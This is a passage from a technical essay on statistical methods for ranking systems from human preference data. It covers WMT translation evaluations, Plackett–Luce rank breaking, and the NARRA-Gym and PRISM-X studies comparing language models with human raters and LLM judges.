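Even with ties dropped, a system could rank lower simply because the random draw put it against strong rivals more often, as Lopez (2012) pointed out in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*. He proposed ranking systems from their head-to-head results. His method draws an arrow between each pair of systems, from the one with more wins to the one with fewer, and weights it by the margin. If the arrows contain no cycles, they determine the order. Otherwise, every possible order contradicts some arrows, and Lopez chose the one that contradicts the smallest total margin.

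Lopez analysed 25 contests from 2010 and 2011. Only nine were free of cycles, and eight of those had eight systems or fewer. In the ninth, the system CU-MARECEK had beaten every rival head to head, but the official score placed it third. Over all 25 contests, Lopez's orders contradicted margins totalling 396 judgements, compared with 1,140 for the official score and 979 for the version of that score without ties.

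His method was bound to do best in that comparison because it minimises exactly this total. Also, a few cycles don't show that raters' preferences are really circular. Three equally good systems will form a cycle by chance a quarter of the time, if the pairwise results are independent and there are no ties, and a contest with 20 systems contains 1,140 sets of three.

To test which method best recovers the right order, Koehn (2012), in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, simulated 10,000 contests between 15 systems of known average quality. The quality of individual translations varied around each system's average, and each simulated ranking of five was split into ten pairs, as at WMT. With 10,000 pairs per contest, Lopez's method put 17.6% of system pairs in the wrong order, compared with 13.2% for the score without ties and 13.1% for Koehn's own method,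 Expected Wins. Expected Wins averages a system's win rates against each opponent, which removes the effect of meeting some opponents more often. Its small advantage over the score without ties suggests that the random draw was already fairly even. But the simulation gives every system the same spread of quality, so it contains no true cycles and cannot test how the methods would handle them.

Koehn also estimated how certain the order was by resampling the pairs 1,000 times and recomputing the order each time. He gave each system the range of ranks left after removing the most extreme 5%, then grouped systems with overlapping ranges into clusters. In the 2012 English–Czech contest, which had about 22,000 pairs, the 13 systems fell into six clusters. The French–English contest had about 13,000 pairs for 15 systems, and only the last-placed system separated from the rest. He concluded that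 WMT needed two to three times as many judgements.

The organisers had published five different rankings for the 2012 English–German contest without advising readers which to trust. Hopkins and May suggested testing ranking methods on real data by fitting each one to some of the comparisons and checking how well it predicts the others. Their own model, a random utility model with normal noise, separates variation in the quality of a system's translations from error in the rater's perception of that quality. It assumes that the rater calls a tie when two translations seem close enough in quality.

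This model predicted better than simple win rates on the 2010 and 2011 data, but on the 2012 data, averaging the two systems' win rates did about equally well. By then, WMT had stopped hiding reference translations among the systems, so raters no longer compared systems with an opponent that nearly always won. A model that accounts for the strength of the opposition therefore helps most when opponents differ greatly. The model was also robust to careless raters, since training it on crowd workers' judgements nearly matched training a simple win-rate model on experts' judgements. The abilities of CU-MARECEK and the two systems ranked above it were so close that any order among them was essentially arbitrary.

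Hopkins and May found that predictions had almost stopped improving after about 1,000 comparisons, while Koehn called for tens of thousands. Their numbers differ because they measured different things. A thousand comparisons can show roughly how often one system beats another, but it takes many more to separate two nearly equal systems with confidence.

Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried to use those comparisons more efficiently by adapting TrueSkill, which Microsoft had developed to match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill estimates each system's ability and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every result. Surprising results change the ability estimates more. TrueSkill can also pick the next pair to compare, favouring systems of similar strength, so raters spend less time confirming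 that a very good system beats a very bad one.

On the 2013 data, TrueSkill correctly predicted 47.9% of win, loss or tie outcomes after training on 400 comparisons, against 47.1% for the Hopkins and May model and 46.5% for Expected Wins. With 6,400 comparisons, the figures were 49.5%, 49.0% and 48.7%. No method that uses only the identities of the two systems could have exceeded 52.5%, because raters' preferences vary so much from sentence to sentence. The choice of formula, which researchers had debated for several years, changed accuracy by about one percentage point. The saving in labour looked more useful, since TrueSkill separated the French–English systems into reasonable clusters with 25,000 pairs, whereas the contest had collected 80,000.

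### Why ten pairs are not ten observations

All of these methods, apart from some of the TrueSkill experiments, relied on rank breaking, which treats the ten pairs from a ranking as ten separate comparisons. This gives analysts more data points than the raters' choices justify, because some results follow from others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. Ten separate comparisons could turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, but there are only 120 ways to rank five systems without ties.

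Suppose five systems are equally good. In one ranking, system A is equally likely to beat 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the others, so its number of wins has a variance of 2. In four independent comparisons, the variance would be only 1. An analyst who treats the pairs from a ranking as independent will therefore report standard errors that are too small by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. For estimating win rates, the ten pairs from one ranking provide about as much information as five independent pairs.

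Sakaguchi and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained TrueSkill on whole rankings. With 400 pairs, its accuracy was 47.9% when the pairs came from separate comparisons and 45.9% when they came from 40 five-way rankings. The gap had closed by 6,400 pairs. But 400 five-way rankings gave 49.2%, 1.3 points more than 400 separate comparisons, so ranking five outputs at once can still be a good use of a rater's time.

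Under the Plackett–Luce model, pairs within a ranking are independent if they have no system in common, such as A with B and C with D. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses only such pairs to keep its statistical tests valid, so a ranking of five yields two pairs instead of ten. Han and Xu use more of the data by keeping all ten pairs and correcting the standard errors. Resampling whole rankings, or all of a rater's rankings together, also preserves the dependence between pairs. Koehn resampled individual pairs, which ignores this dependence, but in his simulations a system's true rank still fell outside the range he estimated for it less than 5% of the time. Real contests have other sources of dependence that he did not simulate. Lopez notes that raters judged runs of consecutive sentences from one document and that many systems shared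 the same underlying software.

### When rank breaking gives the right utilities

Dependence between pairs makes the estimates less precise than they appear, but does not necessarily make them wrong on average. If the Plackett–Luce model holds, pairs read from full rankings follow the Bradley–Terry formula, as in the first section's example. If analysts also keep every pair and weight them equally, the estimates are consistent, meaning they approach the true utilities as rankings accumulate.

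Keeping only some of the pairs can bias the estimates. Suppose an analyst records only the winner's victory over the runner-up for the first section's systems, which have worths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A comes first and C second in 15% of rankings, and the reverse happens in 6.7%. The recorded odds of A beating C are therefore 2.25 to 1, although the true odds are 6 to 1. The fitted utility gap is 0.81 instead of 1.79, and more data will not correct it, because C enters the comparison only when it has done unusually well.

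Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, worked out which ways of splitting full rankings into pairs are consistent. As Khetan and Oh (2016) restate the rule in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, an analyst who compares the item in a given position with any item below it must compare it with every item below it. Comparing the winner with all the others satisfies this rule, as does using all ten pairs from a five-way ranking, but comparing only neighbours in the ranking does not.

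Khetan and Oh extended the analysis to raters who reveal only part of their ranking. With such data, even using every available pair can give wrong estimates. Suppose raters name only the worst of the same three systems, and the analyst records a win over it for each of the other two. C is worst in 70.7% of rankings and A in 7.6%, so the recorded odds of A beating C are 9.3 to 1. This time the method exaggerates the difference between them, giving a fitted gap of 2.23 instead of 1.79.

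Their remedy is to find items whose position is fully known, meaning that every other item is clearly above or below. The analyst compares each of these items only with those below it and gives those comparisons equal weight. The weight can differ between items, and Khetan and Oh show how to choose it for the greatest accuracy. A rater who names only the worst of three systems provides no usable pairs under this rule. The full likelihood can still use the answer by summing over the possible orders, as Allison and Christakis did for ties. That sum becomes unmanageable for long lists, which is the main reason to break rankings into pairs, but it is easy to compute for three or five systems.

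WMT's practice of using all ten pairs was therefore consistent for full rankings, provided the Plackett–Luce model held. Ties complicate this conclusion because the basic model does not allow for them, and they made up 16.8% of the 2010 pairs.

### Back to scores

WMT's rankings were only relative, so they could not show whether one year's systems were better than the previous year's. The number of judgements needed to separate systems also grew with the square of the number of systems. WMT tried direct assessment alongside ranking in 2016 and made it the official method in 2017. Raters scored one translation at a time from 0 to 100. The organisers adjusted for each rater's strictness and screened out crowd workers who failed to mark down deliberately damaged translations. In the 2016 trial, the two methods put the systems in much the same order, so the organisers could switch without losing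 much information about which systems were best.

The low agreement of 2007 does not rule this out, because the average of many people's scores can be stable even though two people may often disagree about a single sentence. The switch also did not show that scoring is always better. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) compared direct assessment, pairwise ranking and a hybrid of the two, and the hybrid came closer to the true values with less work from raters.

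WMT has since added more detail to the scores. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes two protocols, MQM and ESA, as the de facto gold standards in WMT's campaigns. In MQM, raters mark each error in a translation with its type and severity, and a formula turns these into a score. In ESA, raters mark errors without classifying them by type, then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. Both were in use in 2025, when Juraska, Domhan and colleagues entered a system that predicts both kinds of score in WMT's contest for automatic evaluation (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025). *Pearmut* (2026) lists the organisers' 2026 report in its references as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. The word "contrastive" suggests that raters once again see competing translations together.

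RATE, a 2025 protocol that *Beyond Prompts* uses for English–Russian translations, also returns to separate scores for accuracy and fluency, much like those WMT used in 2007.

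## NARRA-Gym: a separate utility for each of eleven rubric dimensions

*NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models as interactive storytellers. Twelve people scored stories on a five-point scale, and the analysis uses only the order of each person's scores. The paper reports results for nine models that were available in the spring of 2026.

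A session begins when a user describes a situation or mood, such as feeling stuck in a routine. The model turns this into a premise, a setting, a cast, an outline and an opening scene. The user then steers the story by choosing from a list or typing freely, and the model writes what happens next. Every model runs inside the same software, which records the plot and advances the story when it stalls. A session takes about 20 minutes.

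The rubric has eleven dimensions:

| Group | Dimension | What the rater judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story quality | Relevance | Fit with the user's situation |
| | Coherence | Consistency of plot and characters |
| | Empathy | Grasp of the user's emotional situation |
| | Surprise | Fresh turns that still belong in the story |
| | Engagement | Pull to keep reading |
| | Complexity | Layers of tension and depth |
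| | Character shaping | Depth of characters and their relationships |
| User experience | Satisfaction | Satisfaction with the story overall |
| | Perceived quality | Overall quality of the story |
| | Process helpfulness | Help with the emotional task |
| | Reuse intent | Willingness to use the system again |

### From scores to thirteen fits

The twelve participants made 80 evaluations. Each person brought their own situation and tried three to eight models in random order, without knowing which was which. They scored each session as soon as it ended, because after an hour with several models they found the early ones hard to compare. They could change earlier scores before submitting the whole group. The scores therefore already involve some comparison, since a rater might lower a 4 to a 3 after seeing a better story.

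For each rater and each dimension, Huang and colleagues sorted the models by score and treated the result as a partial ranking. They fitted the Plackett–Luce model separately to each dimension. For two further fits, they ranked the models by each rater's average over the seven story scores and by the average over the four experience scores. All thirteen sets of utilities come from the same 80 evaluations.

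Converting ratings into rankings is common. The CRAN page for the R package PlackettLuce, for example, uses Netflix film ratings converted to preferences. But raters might order the stories differently if they had to rank them directly. Data from PRISM-X, the next evaluation, can help to check this.

### Human raters and LLM judges

Huang and colleagues also ran a larger test without human raters. Each of the nine models told a story to the same eight invented users, and three language models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored all 72 sessions on the rubric.

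Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 took the first two places for both story quality and user experience, with both the LLM judges and the human raters. The judges and raters ordered the remaining models differently. Qwen3.5 and Doubao did better with humans on story quality than the judges' scores suggested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did comparatively well on user experience.

Narra·Gym's *Interactive Narrative Agent Evaluation*, a project page last updated on 7 May 2026, has a preliminary leaderboard with a number for each of eight models on each dimension. It gives no unit, but the numbers are probably worths from the human study. In seven of the eleven columns they multiply to between 0.98 and 1.02, as worths do when an analyst has centred the utilities on zero. The other four columns have products between 0.5 and 1.9, so this reading isn't certain. The order does fit the human results in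 the paper:

| Model | LLM judges: story quality | LLM judges: user experience | Leaderboard average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.90 | 3.86 | 2.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 3.20 | 3.04 | not listed |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.17 | 3.07 | 1.65 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.14 | 3.03 | 0.63 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 2.73 | 2.62 | 0.82 |
| GLM-5.1 (GLM-5 on the leaderboard) | 2.68 | 2.60 | 0.51 |
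| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.56 | 2.49 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.43 | 2.29 | 0.85 |

The judges' agreement on first place is encouraging, although the winner, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was judging its own stories among others. Its lead doesn't depend on its own scores, because Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it an average of 4.92 out of 5. The judges did not fully agree on second place, and Gemini put GPT-5.4 there, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

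The leaderboard order and the judges' order have a rank correlation of −0.6 for the five lowest models that appear in both lists. Huang and colleagues suggest that judges miss what users feel while taking part, such as whether the pace seems natural or an emotional turn feels earned. They also compared human and LLM scores for the stories from the human study and still found differences, so the invented users aren't the only cause. Human scores were most clearly higher than the judges' on the four experience dimensions, while the differences on relevance and coherence were smaller and less consistent.

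This explanation is plausible, but chance could produce much of the disagreement. Two random rankings of five models have a correlation at least as strong as −0.6, in either direction, about 35% of the time. Some of the judges' scores are also very close, with DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 all within 0.06 points of each other on story quality.

### What 80 evaluations can show

A ranking of *n* models has *n* − 1 informative choice stages. If each of the twelve raters submitted one group, each fit has at most 80 − 12 = 68 such stages. Each fit estimates eight free parameters for nine models, or seven if the human study covered only the eight models on the leaderboard.

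We can work out roughly how precise the utilities could be. Suppose all *K* models are equally good, every pair meets equally often, there are no ties, and the Plackett–Luce model is correct. The curvature of the log-likelihood then gives

variance of the gap between two models ≈ 2(*K* − 1) / Σ(*n* − H*ₙ*)

where the sum runs over the groups and H*ₙ* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. Eight groups of seven and four groups of six make 80 evaluations, and for these the sum is 49.5. With nine models, the standard error of a gap is √(16/49.5) = 0.57. With eight models it is 0.53.

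A 95% interval around a gap of zero would therefore run from about −1.1 to 1.1, which corresponds to win rates between 25% and 75%. If one model has a true 57% chance of beating another, which is a gap of 0.3, the study would put them in the wrong order about 30% of the time. The study can still detect large differences between the best and worst models, but the order of the models in between will be unstable even if human raters and LLM judges have exactly the same preferences.

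Huang and colleagues report no standard errors or intervals for the utilities, and no confidence sets for the ranks. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), who include Huang's co-author Stefan Feuerriegel, object that many ways of ranking language models either make restrictive assumptions or, when they use flexible machine learning methods, lack valid measures of uncertainty. Their method estimates a broader family of ranking scores, including those of the Bradley–Terry model, without assuming a fixed formula. Flexible methods usually need more data, though, so this one would not make up for having only twelve raters.

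### Ties that the scale forces

A rater who scores six or more models on a five-point scale must give at least two of them the same score. With one group per rater, at least seven of the twelve groups had such a tie on every dimension. If only six groups had contained six or more models, the study could have had at most 6 × 8 + 6 × 5 = 78 evaluations, but it had 80.

Reuse intent is worse, because the human form offered only three answers for it. Any group of four or more models then has a tie, which applies to at least nine groups. (This item also has half the range of the other three experience items, so it counts for less in their average unless the researchers rescaled it.)

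These ties reduce the information in each fit. Five possible scores can sort a group into at most five levels, with four boundaries between them. Twelve groups therefore have at most 48 boundaries on a five-point dimension, compared with 68 choice stages in rankings without ties. For reuse intent, seven or eight free parameters must be estimated from at most 24 boundaries. There would be even fewer if raters avoided the extreme scores. The two aggregates lose much less information, since a sum of seven five-point scores can take 29 values and eight models need not tie.

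The formula that Huang and colleagues give has no term for ties, and they do not say how they ordered models with equal scores. They could have used one of the tie models from the section on fitting, or broken ties at random. Sorting software often leaves tied items in file order, which is harder to notice. If two equally good models tie 30% of the time and otherwise win equally often, the one that always comes first in the file is recorded as winning 65% of the comparisons, which gives it a false utility lead of 0.62. Random tie-breaking avoids this bias, but the utilities then change each time the analysis is run. With so few rankings, the choice of tie-breaking method could easily reorder the middle of the table.

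### What ranking removes and what it discards

The three LLM judges differed widely in severity. Across the same sessions, GPT-5.4-mini gave an average score of 1.97, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 3.22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 3.58. The 1.6-point gap between the strictest and most lenient judges is larger than the 1.5-point gap in story quality between the best and worst storytellers.

This does little harm in the automated test, since every judge scored every model, but it matters more in the human study, where raters saw different models. Suppose a strict rater gives model A a 2 and model B a 1, and a lenient rater gives B a 4 and C a 3. Both raters' scores fit the order A, B, C, but the averages are 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 3 for C, which reverses that order. Converting each rater's scores to a ranking avoids this mistake.

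Converting scores to ranks also removes differences in how widely raters spread their scores. Gemini's averages for the nine models covered 2.28 points and GPT-5.4-mini's covered only 1.30, so Gemini's scores have more influence on a plain average. After conversion, both judges have the same influence unless one gives many ties.

Ranking discards the size of score differences, so scores of 5, 4 and 1 become the same ranking as scores of 5, 2 and 1. The fitted distances between models reflect only how consistently raters agree. If all twelve raters give one model a 4 and another a 3, the first model's lead in utility is infinite because it is never beaten. If instead eight raters give the first model a 5 and the second a 1, while the other four give them a 3 and a 4 respectively, the first model's average lead in the scores rises from 1 point to 2.3, but the utility gap is only 0.69.

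In a system that people use when they are distressed, occasional severe failures may matter more than a slightly lower average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-highest average in the automated test, but its story-quality scores for the eight users ranged from 1.38 to 4.52. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never scored below 3.00.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes another use for the scores themselves. LLM judges scored sets of story components one at a time, and the researchers varied the labels attached to them. An individual score can show that a label raised or lowered an item's rating, even if the order of the items stays the same. But the researchers had not compared their rubric with human ratings, and they say this would be necessary before treating its scores as absolute measures of quality.

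Analysts can also correct for severity by estimating an offset for each rater and subtracting it, which preserves the size of the gaps between scores. In the example with A, B and C, this recovers the right order with a gap of one point between neighbours. Huang and colleagues propose such a correction for future versions of their LLM judging. To use it, analysts have to assume that a step from 1 to 2 means as much as a step from 4 to 5, and that all raters use the steps in the same way. Publishing the corrected scores next to the utilities would let readers see whether the method changes the results.

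### One situation per rater

Some situations are also harder to write about than others. Averaged over the nine models, the judges' story-quality scores were 2.49 for Sara, an exhausted new mother, and 3.71 for Hye-jin, a composer with creative block. In the human study, all of a rater's sessions began from that rater's own situation, so ranking the models within each rater removes the effect of the situation's difficulty as well as the rater's severity.

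It cannot remove the effect of a good or bad match between a model and a particular situation. Sara was the hardest user on average, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 got its best score, 4.57, with her. Its worst score was 3.00 with Mei, a doctoral student ashamed of being unable to work on her dissertation, because the model treated her shame as a planning problem too early.

Each situation in the human study belonged to one rater, so if a rater put Claude Opus 4.6 last, it is unclear whether the reason was the rater's taste or the way the model handled that situation. The utilities average over both. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict how much people will like stories about their own lives. The rater is also the best judge of whether a story captured their feelings. But twelve situations are a small sample of what people might bring, and a different twelve could favour different models.

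To separate the two effects, researchers could have several people rate stories about the same situation and have each person rate stories about several situations. With enough data, they could then fit a Plackett–Luce tree, a feature of the PlackettLuce package (RDocumentation). The tree splits the rankings by characteristics such as the rater's age or the type of situation and estimates separate worths for each subgroup. Twelve groups are far too few for this, and collecting more would be slow. The 80 evaluations, at 20 minutes each, already took participants about 27 hours in total.

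### Confidence sets for ranks

Readers of a leaderboard usually care about ranks, so a natural way to report the uncertainty is to give each model a set of possible ranks. We can work out these sets from the pairs of models that the data can separate. If two of nine models are clearly better than a given model and three are clearly worse, its rank must be between 3 and 6. To be confident in all the sets together, we need to be confident in all the pairwise conclusions at once.

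The leaderboard's satisfaction column gives an idea of how such sets could look. Suppose its numbers are worths and come from a study the same size as the paper's. One approach uses Tukey's test to compare every pair of models at once. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) attributes this approach to Al Mohamad and colleagues. With eight models and a standard error of 0.53, the test can order two models only if their utilities differ by about 1.6 or more, which corresponds to a win rate of at least 83% for the higher-ranked model.

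| Model | Worth | Utility | Possible ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.89 | 1.36 | 1 to 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.97 | 0.68 | 1 to 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.73 | 0.55 | 1 to 7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1 to 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | −0.22 | 1 to 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.64 | −0.45 | 2 to 8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 0.59 | −0.53 | 2 to 8 |
| GLM-5 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 4 to 8 |

Even the first-placed model could be fifth. The true sets would probably be wider, because ties and unequal worths both increase the standard errors.

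This calculation also assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful with twelve raters. The usual theory behind bootstrap resampling doesn't apply when two models are nearly equal, because ranks change by whole places and a tiny change in the data can swap them. Chandra and Xie therefore look for sets that contain the true ranks with at least the stated probability at the actual sample size.

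Their method models the randomness behind each choice. For example, with the worths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the first section, a hidden number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 could decide what a rater picks. The rater picks A if the number is below 0.6, B if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and C if it is above 0.9. If we knew the hidden numbers behind many choices from the same three items, we could use the picks to estimate the boundaries, and so how the worths compare.

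We know only the distribution of these hidden numbers. The analyst defines a region that contains them with 95% probability, tries values throughout it, and keeps every ranking of the items that at least one set of values allows. The kept rankings therefore include the true one at least 95% of the time. An optional second step discards rankings that reverse too many pairs relative to the estimated order, which keeps the computation manageable but slightly lowers the guaranteed probability.

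Chandra and Xie tried this on ten jokes from the Jester dataset. Ten users each chose their favourite from each of the 120 possible groups of three, making 1,200 choices. On average, the 95% set for a joke contained 5.6 of the ten possible ranks, compared with 7.0 for a bootstrap method. The set for the favourite joke contained only first and second place, but the set for one of its rivals ran from first to eighth. With 80 users and 9,600 choices, the average set shrank to 1.8 ranks, compared with 3.0 for the bootstrap.

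A study of ten users and ten jokes is about the same size as NARRA-Gym's, and even these sets may be too narrow. Jester is a collection of ratings, so a user's 120 choices presumably all follow from one ordering of the ten jokes, but the method treats them as independent. The guarantee is also weaker here than in the general theory. For the Plackett–Luce case, Chandra and Xie describe a region that bounds each of the sorted hidden numbers separately with 95% probability, so the probability that all of them fall within their bounds is lower. Their simulations tested other kinds of data, such as football scores and hospital results, but not Plackett–Luce choices.

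In those simulations, the middle ranks were the hardest to determine. With 16 simulated populations, the sets averaged about 7 ranks in length at the two ends and 11 in the middle. A population in the middle has close rivals both above and below it, while one at the top has them only below. The same would be true of the storytellers, which is another reason to expect human and LLM rankings to agree about the top and differ below it.

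NARRA-Gym could not apply the Plackett–Luce version of the method as it stands. That version needs many top choices from the same small sets of items, but NARRA-Gym's raters ranked three to eight models each and may rarely have seen the same combination. An extension would have to assign a hidden number to every choice stage and find a new way to compare worths across groups that only partly overlap.

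## PRISM-X: full rankings of four models on two questions

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked 530 people from 52 countries to compare four language models. Everyone saw all four and ranked them directly, so the study avoids the forced ties and patchy comparisons of NARRA-Gym. The participants had all taken part in an earlier study, PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models in 2023. Kirk and colleagues trained two of the four models on those ratings:

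- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.
- The jointly tuned model was the base model with further training on the pooled PRISM ratings.
- The individually tuned model had the same extra training, but also learned a short numerical code for each person from that person's own ratings.
- The prompted model was an untuned Llama whose instructions included a description of the user. For some participants, this description drew on their PRISM conversations and ratings.

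Each person completed four trials, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they typed one opening message, saw a reply from every model and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four models side by side for at least two minutes. The interface hid the models' names and shuffled their positions. Afterwards, participants ranked the four conversations by preference, and again by how likely it seemed that the model knew their preferences and had adapted to them. Finally, they rated each conversation from 0 to 100 on both questions and on how engaging it was.

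### The worths, and what the ratings added

Technical errors affected about 6.7% of conversations. A model that returns an error message will often finish last whatever the quality of its other replies, so Kirk and colleagues fitted the Plackett–Luce model only to trials without errors, of which there were about 1,850. The worths, with 95% intervals, were:

| Model | Preference | Felt personalised |
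| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.22 (0.21 to 0.23) | 0.21 (0.20 to 0.22) |
| Jointly tuned | 0.30 (0.29 to 0.32) | 0.30 (0.29 to 0.32) |
| Individually tuned | 0.31 (0.30 to 0.32) | 0.32 (0.30 to 0.33) |
| Prompted | 0.17 (0.16 to 0.18) | 0.17 (0.16 to 0.18) |

On preference, the individually tuned model has a predicted win rate of 59% against the base model and 65% against the prompted one. Against the jointly tuned model it is only 51%, with an interval from 49% to 53%. Both tuned models led partly because their replies were longer.

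For this many rankings, the formula in the previous section gives a standard error of about 0.04 for a utility gap, compared with 0.57 for NARRA-Gym. The formula treats all rankings as independent, although most people in PRISM-X supplied four. The published intervals are about as wide as the formula implies, so they probably also treat the rankings as independent and may be slightly too narrow.

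The two columns are almost the same, which is odd given the information each model had. The jointly tuned model had no information about individual users, yet it scored 0.30 for feeling personalised. The prompted model had a description of the user and scored 0.17. The second question therefore measured an impression, and people may have felt that the replies they liked were more personal.

The prompted model's worth is also an average over four variants, because Kirk and colleagues varied the model's size and the kind of description. They call the differences minimal, but participants rated the larger model's conversations six points lower than the smaller one's.

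The ratings put the models in the same order as the rankings. On preference, the individually tuned model scored 5.8 points above the base model, the jointly tuned model 4.3 above, and the prompted model 3.6 below. The two tuned models' ratings also differed, by 1.5 points for preference, 1.5 for feeling personalised and 1.8 for engagement. All three differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In the preference rankings, the difference between these two models was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.31 using only first places, p = 0.075 using full rankings).

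This isn't strong evidence that ratings are more sensitive, because the preference gap was 2.2 standard errors in the ratings and 1.8 in the full rankings, on either side of the significance threshold. Using the full rankings helped more, reducing the standard error of the gap between the tuned models from 0.057 to 0.041, about as much as doubling the number of trials would have.

### First places against full rankings

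Kirk and colleagues also ran two regressions on nearly all the trials, with adjustments for errors. One used only first places, and the other used the full rankings through the rank-ordered logit, which is economists' name for the Plackett–Luce formula. The results for preference are odds ratios, meaning each model's worth divided by the base model's:

| Model | First places only | Full rankings |
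| --- | --- | --- |
| Jointly tuned | 1.60 (1.42 to 1.82) | 1.30 (1.20 to 1.41) |
| Individually tuned | 1.70 (1.51 to 1.92) | 1.40 (1.30 to 1.51) |
| Prompted | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.93) | 0.77 (0.71 to 0.83) |

If the Plackett–Luce model is right, both columns estimate the same quantities, and ignoring the lower ranks should only make the estimates less precise. Kirk and colleagues say the different analyses lead to substantively identical conclusions, which is true of the order of the models. They do not test whether the sizes of the estimates differ, so the interpretation that follows is not one of their findings.

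Chance is an unlikely explanation. The lead over the base model, measured in utilities, shrinks by 0.21 for the jointly tuned model and 0.19 for the individually tuned one. Each difference is about 2.7 standard errors if the two columns are treated as coming from separate groups of people. Because both columns come from the same rankings, their errors should largely move together, and the true standard errors are probably smaller. The adjustment for errors doesn't explain the smaller leads either, since they also appear in the error-free trials, where first places give odds ratios of 1.58 and 1.66 and the worths from full rankings give about 1.36 and 1.41.

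The practical effect is small. In the error-free trials, the individually tuned model came first about 33% of the time and the base model about 20%, while the worths estimated from full rankings predict 31% and 22%. The discrepancy matters more as evidence that the Plackett–Luce assumptions do not quite hold.

### Why the lower ranks might shrink the gaps

Marketing researchers and economists have seen this pattern before. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace it to Chapman and Staelin (1982), who found that estimates changed as more ranks went into the fit. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that estimates often shrink steadily with each added rank.

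The usual explanation is that people take less care over the lower ranks. Someone may know which of four chatbots they liked best but hardly care which was third. If they order the rest almost at random, the later choice stages make the chatbots look equally good, and including those stages moves the estimated utilities closer together. Hausman and Ruud's model allows for this by multiplying all the utilities at each stage by a number that is 1 at the first stage and lower at stages where choices are noisier.

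Noise of this kind should shrink every gap, but the prompted model's gap from the base model did not shrink. This is partly an effect of using the base model as the reference. Centring the utilities on zero gives a clearer picture:

| Model | First places only | Full rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Jointly tuned | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Individually tuned | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Prompted | −0.42 | −0.35 |

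The utilities of all four models move towards the average, and their standard deviation falls by 26%. The prompted model appears unchanged in the odds ratios only because the base model's utility moved in the same direction.

Non-Gumbel noise in people's utilities can have the same effect as careless ranking. Yan and Yoo simulated people who ranked consistently but whose utilities had normal noise. With three items and true utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, the estimates for the top two were 2.33 and 1.30 from first places, but 1.97 and 0.95 from full rankings. In another simulation, with four electricity suppliers and 1,195 rankings, a standard test wrongly found inconsistent ranking in 99% of samples.

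The Plackett–Luce model assumes Gumbel noise, which has a short left tail, so a good system should rarely do very badly. Normal noise has a longer left tail, so good systems finish last more often than the model predicts, and the fitted gaps shrink. For four closely matched systems with normal noise, full rankings should give gaps about 23% smaller than first places do, based on the average spacing of four normal draws. The average shrinkage in PRISM-X was close to this, at 26%, so it could have occurred without any careless ranking.

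*Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (Allison and Christakis, 1994) points out that differences between raters can have the same effect. Suppose every rater follows the Plackett–Luce model exactly, but half give systems A, B and C worths of 8, 1 and 1, while the other half give all three a worth of 1. Across all rankings, A comes first 2.6 times as often as B. Among the rankings with C first, A beats B by only 1.4 to 1, because most raters who favor A put it first, so these rankings come mainly from raters with no preference.

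A further complication is that the two tuned models share a base model and training data, which makes them similar, like the red and blue buses of the first section. But this similarity should produce the opposite pattern, as in the earlier example with one terse and two chatty systems, where the chatty systems did better in full rankings than in first places. If the similarity had any effect, it probably hid some of the shrinkage.

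None of this explains why the base model moved most. It may have been a middle option that few people ranked first or last, which would help it in full rankings. The Plackett–Luce model cannot represent this because it gives every system the same spread. The difference could also be due to chance, given how imprecise the first-place estimates are.

A formal test needs the standard error of the difference between the two sets of estimates. The classic method is the Hausman test, which compares an estimator that is reliable under weaker assumptions with one that is more precise if stronger assumptions hold. But the test is not valid for clustered data, according to the manual page for Stata's *hausman* command, and PRISM-X has up to four rankings from each person. Resampling by rater, as in the section on fitting, would solve this. The analyst would compute both sets of estimates in each resample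 and record the difference. Kirk and colleagues have released the data needed to do this.

A significant result would not show that people ranked carelessly. To test for carelessness, researchers could ask participants to rank the same conversations twice and check whether the lower places change more than the top one.

### Tests that use the choice stages

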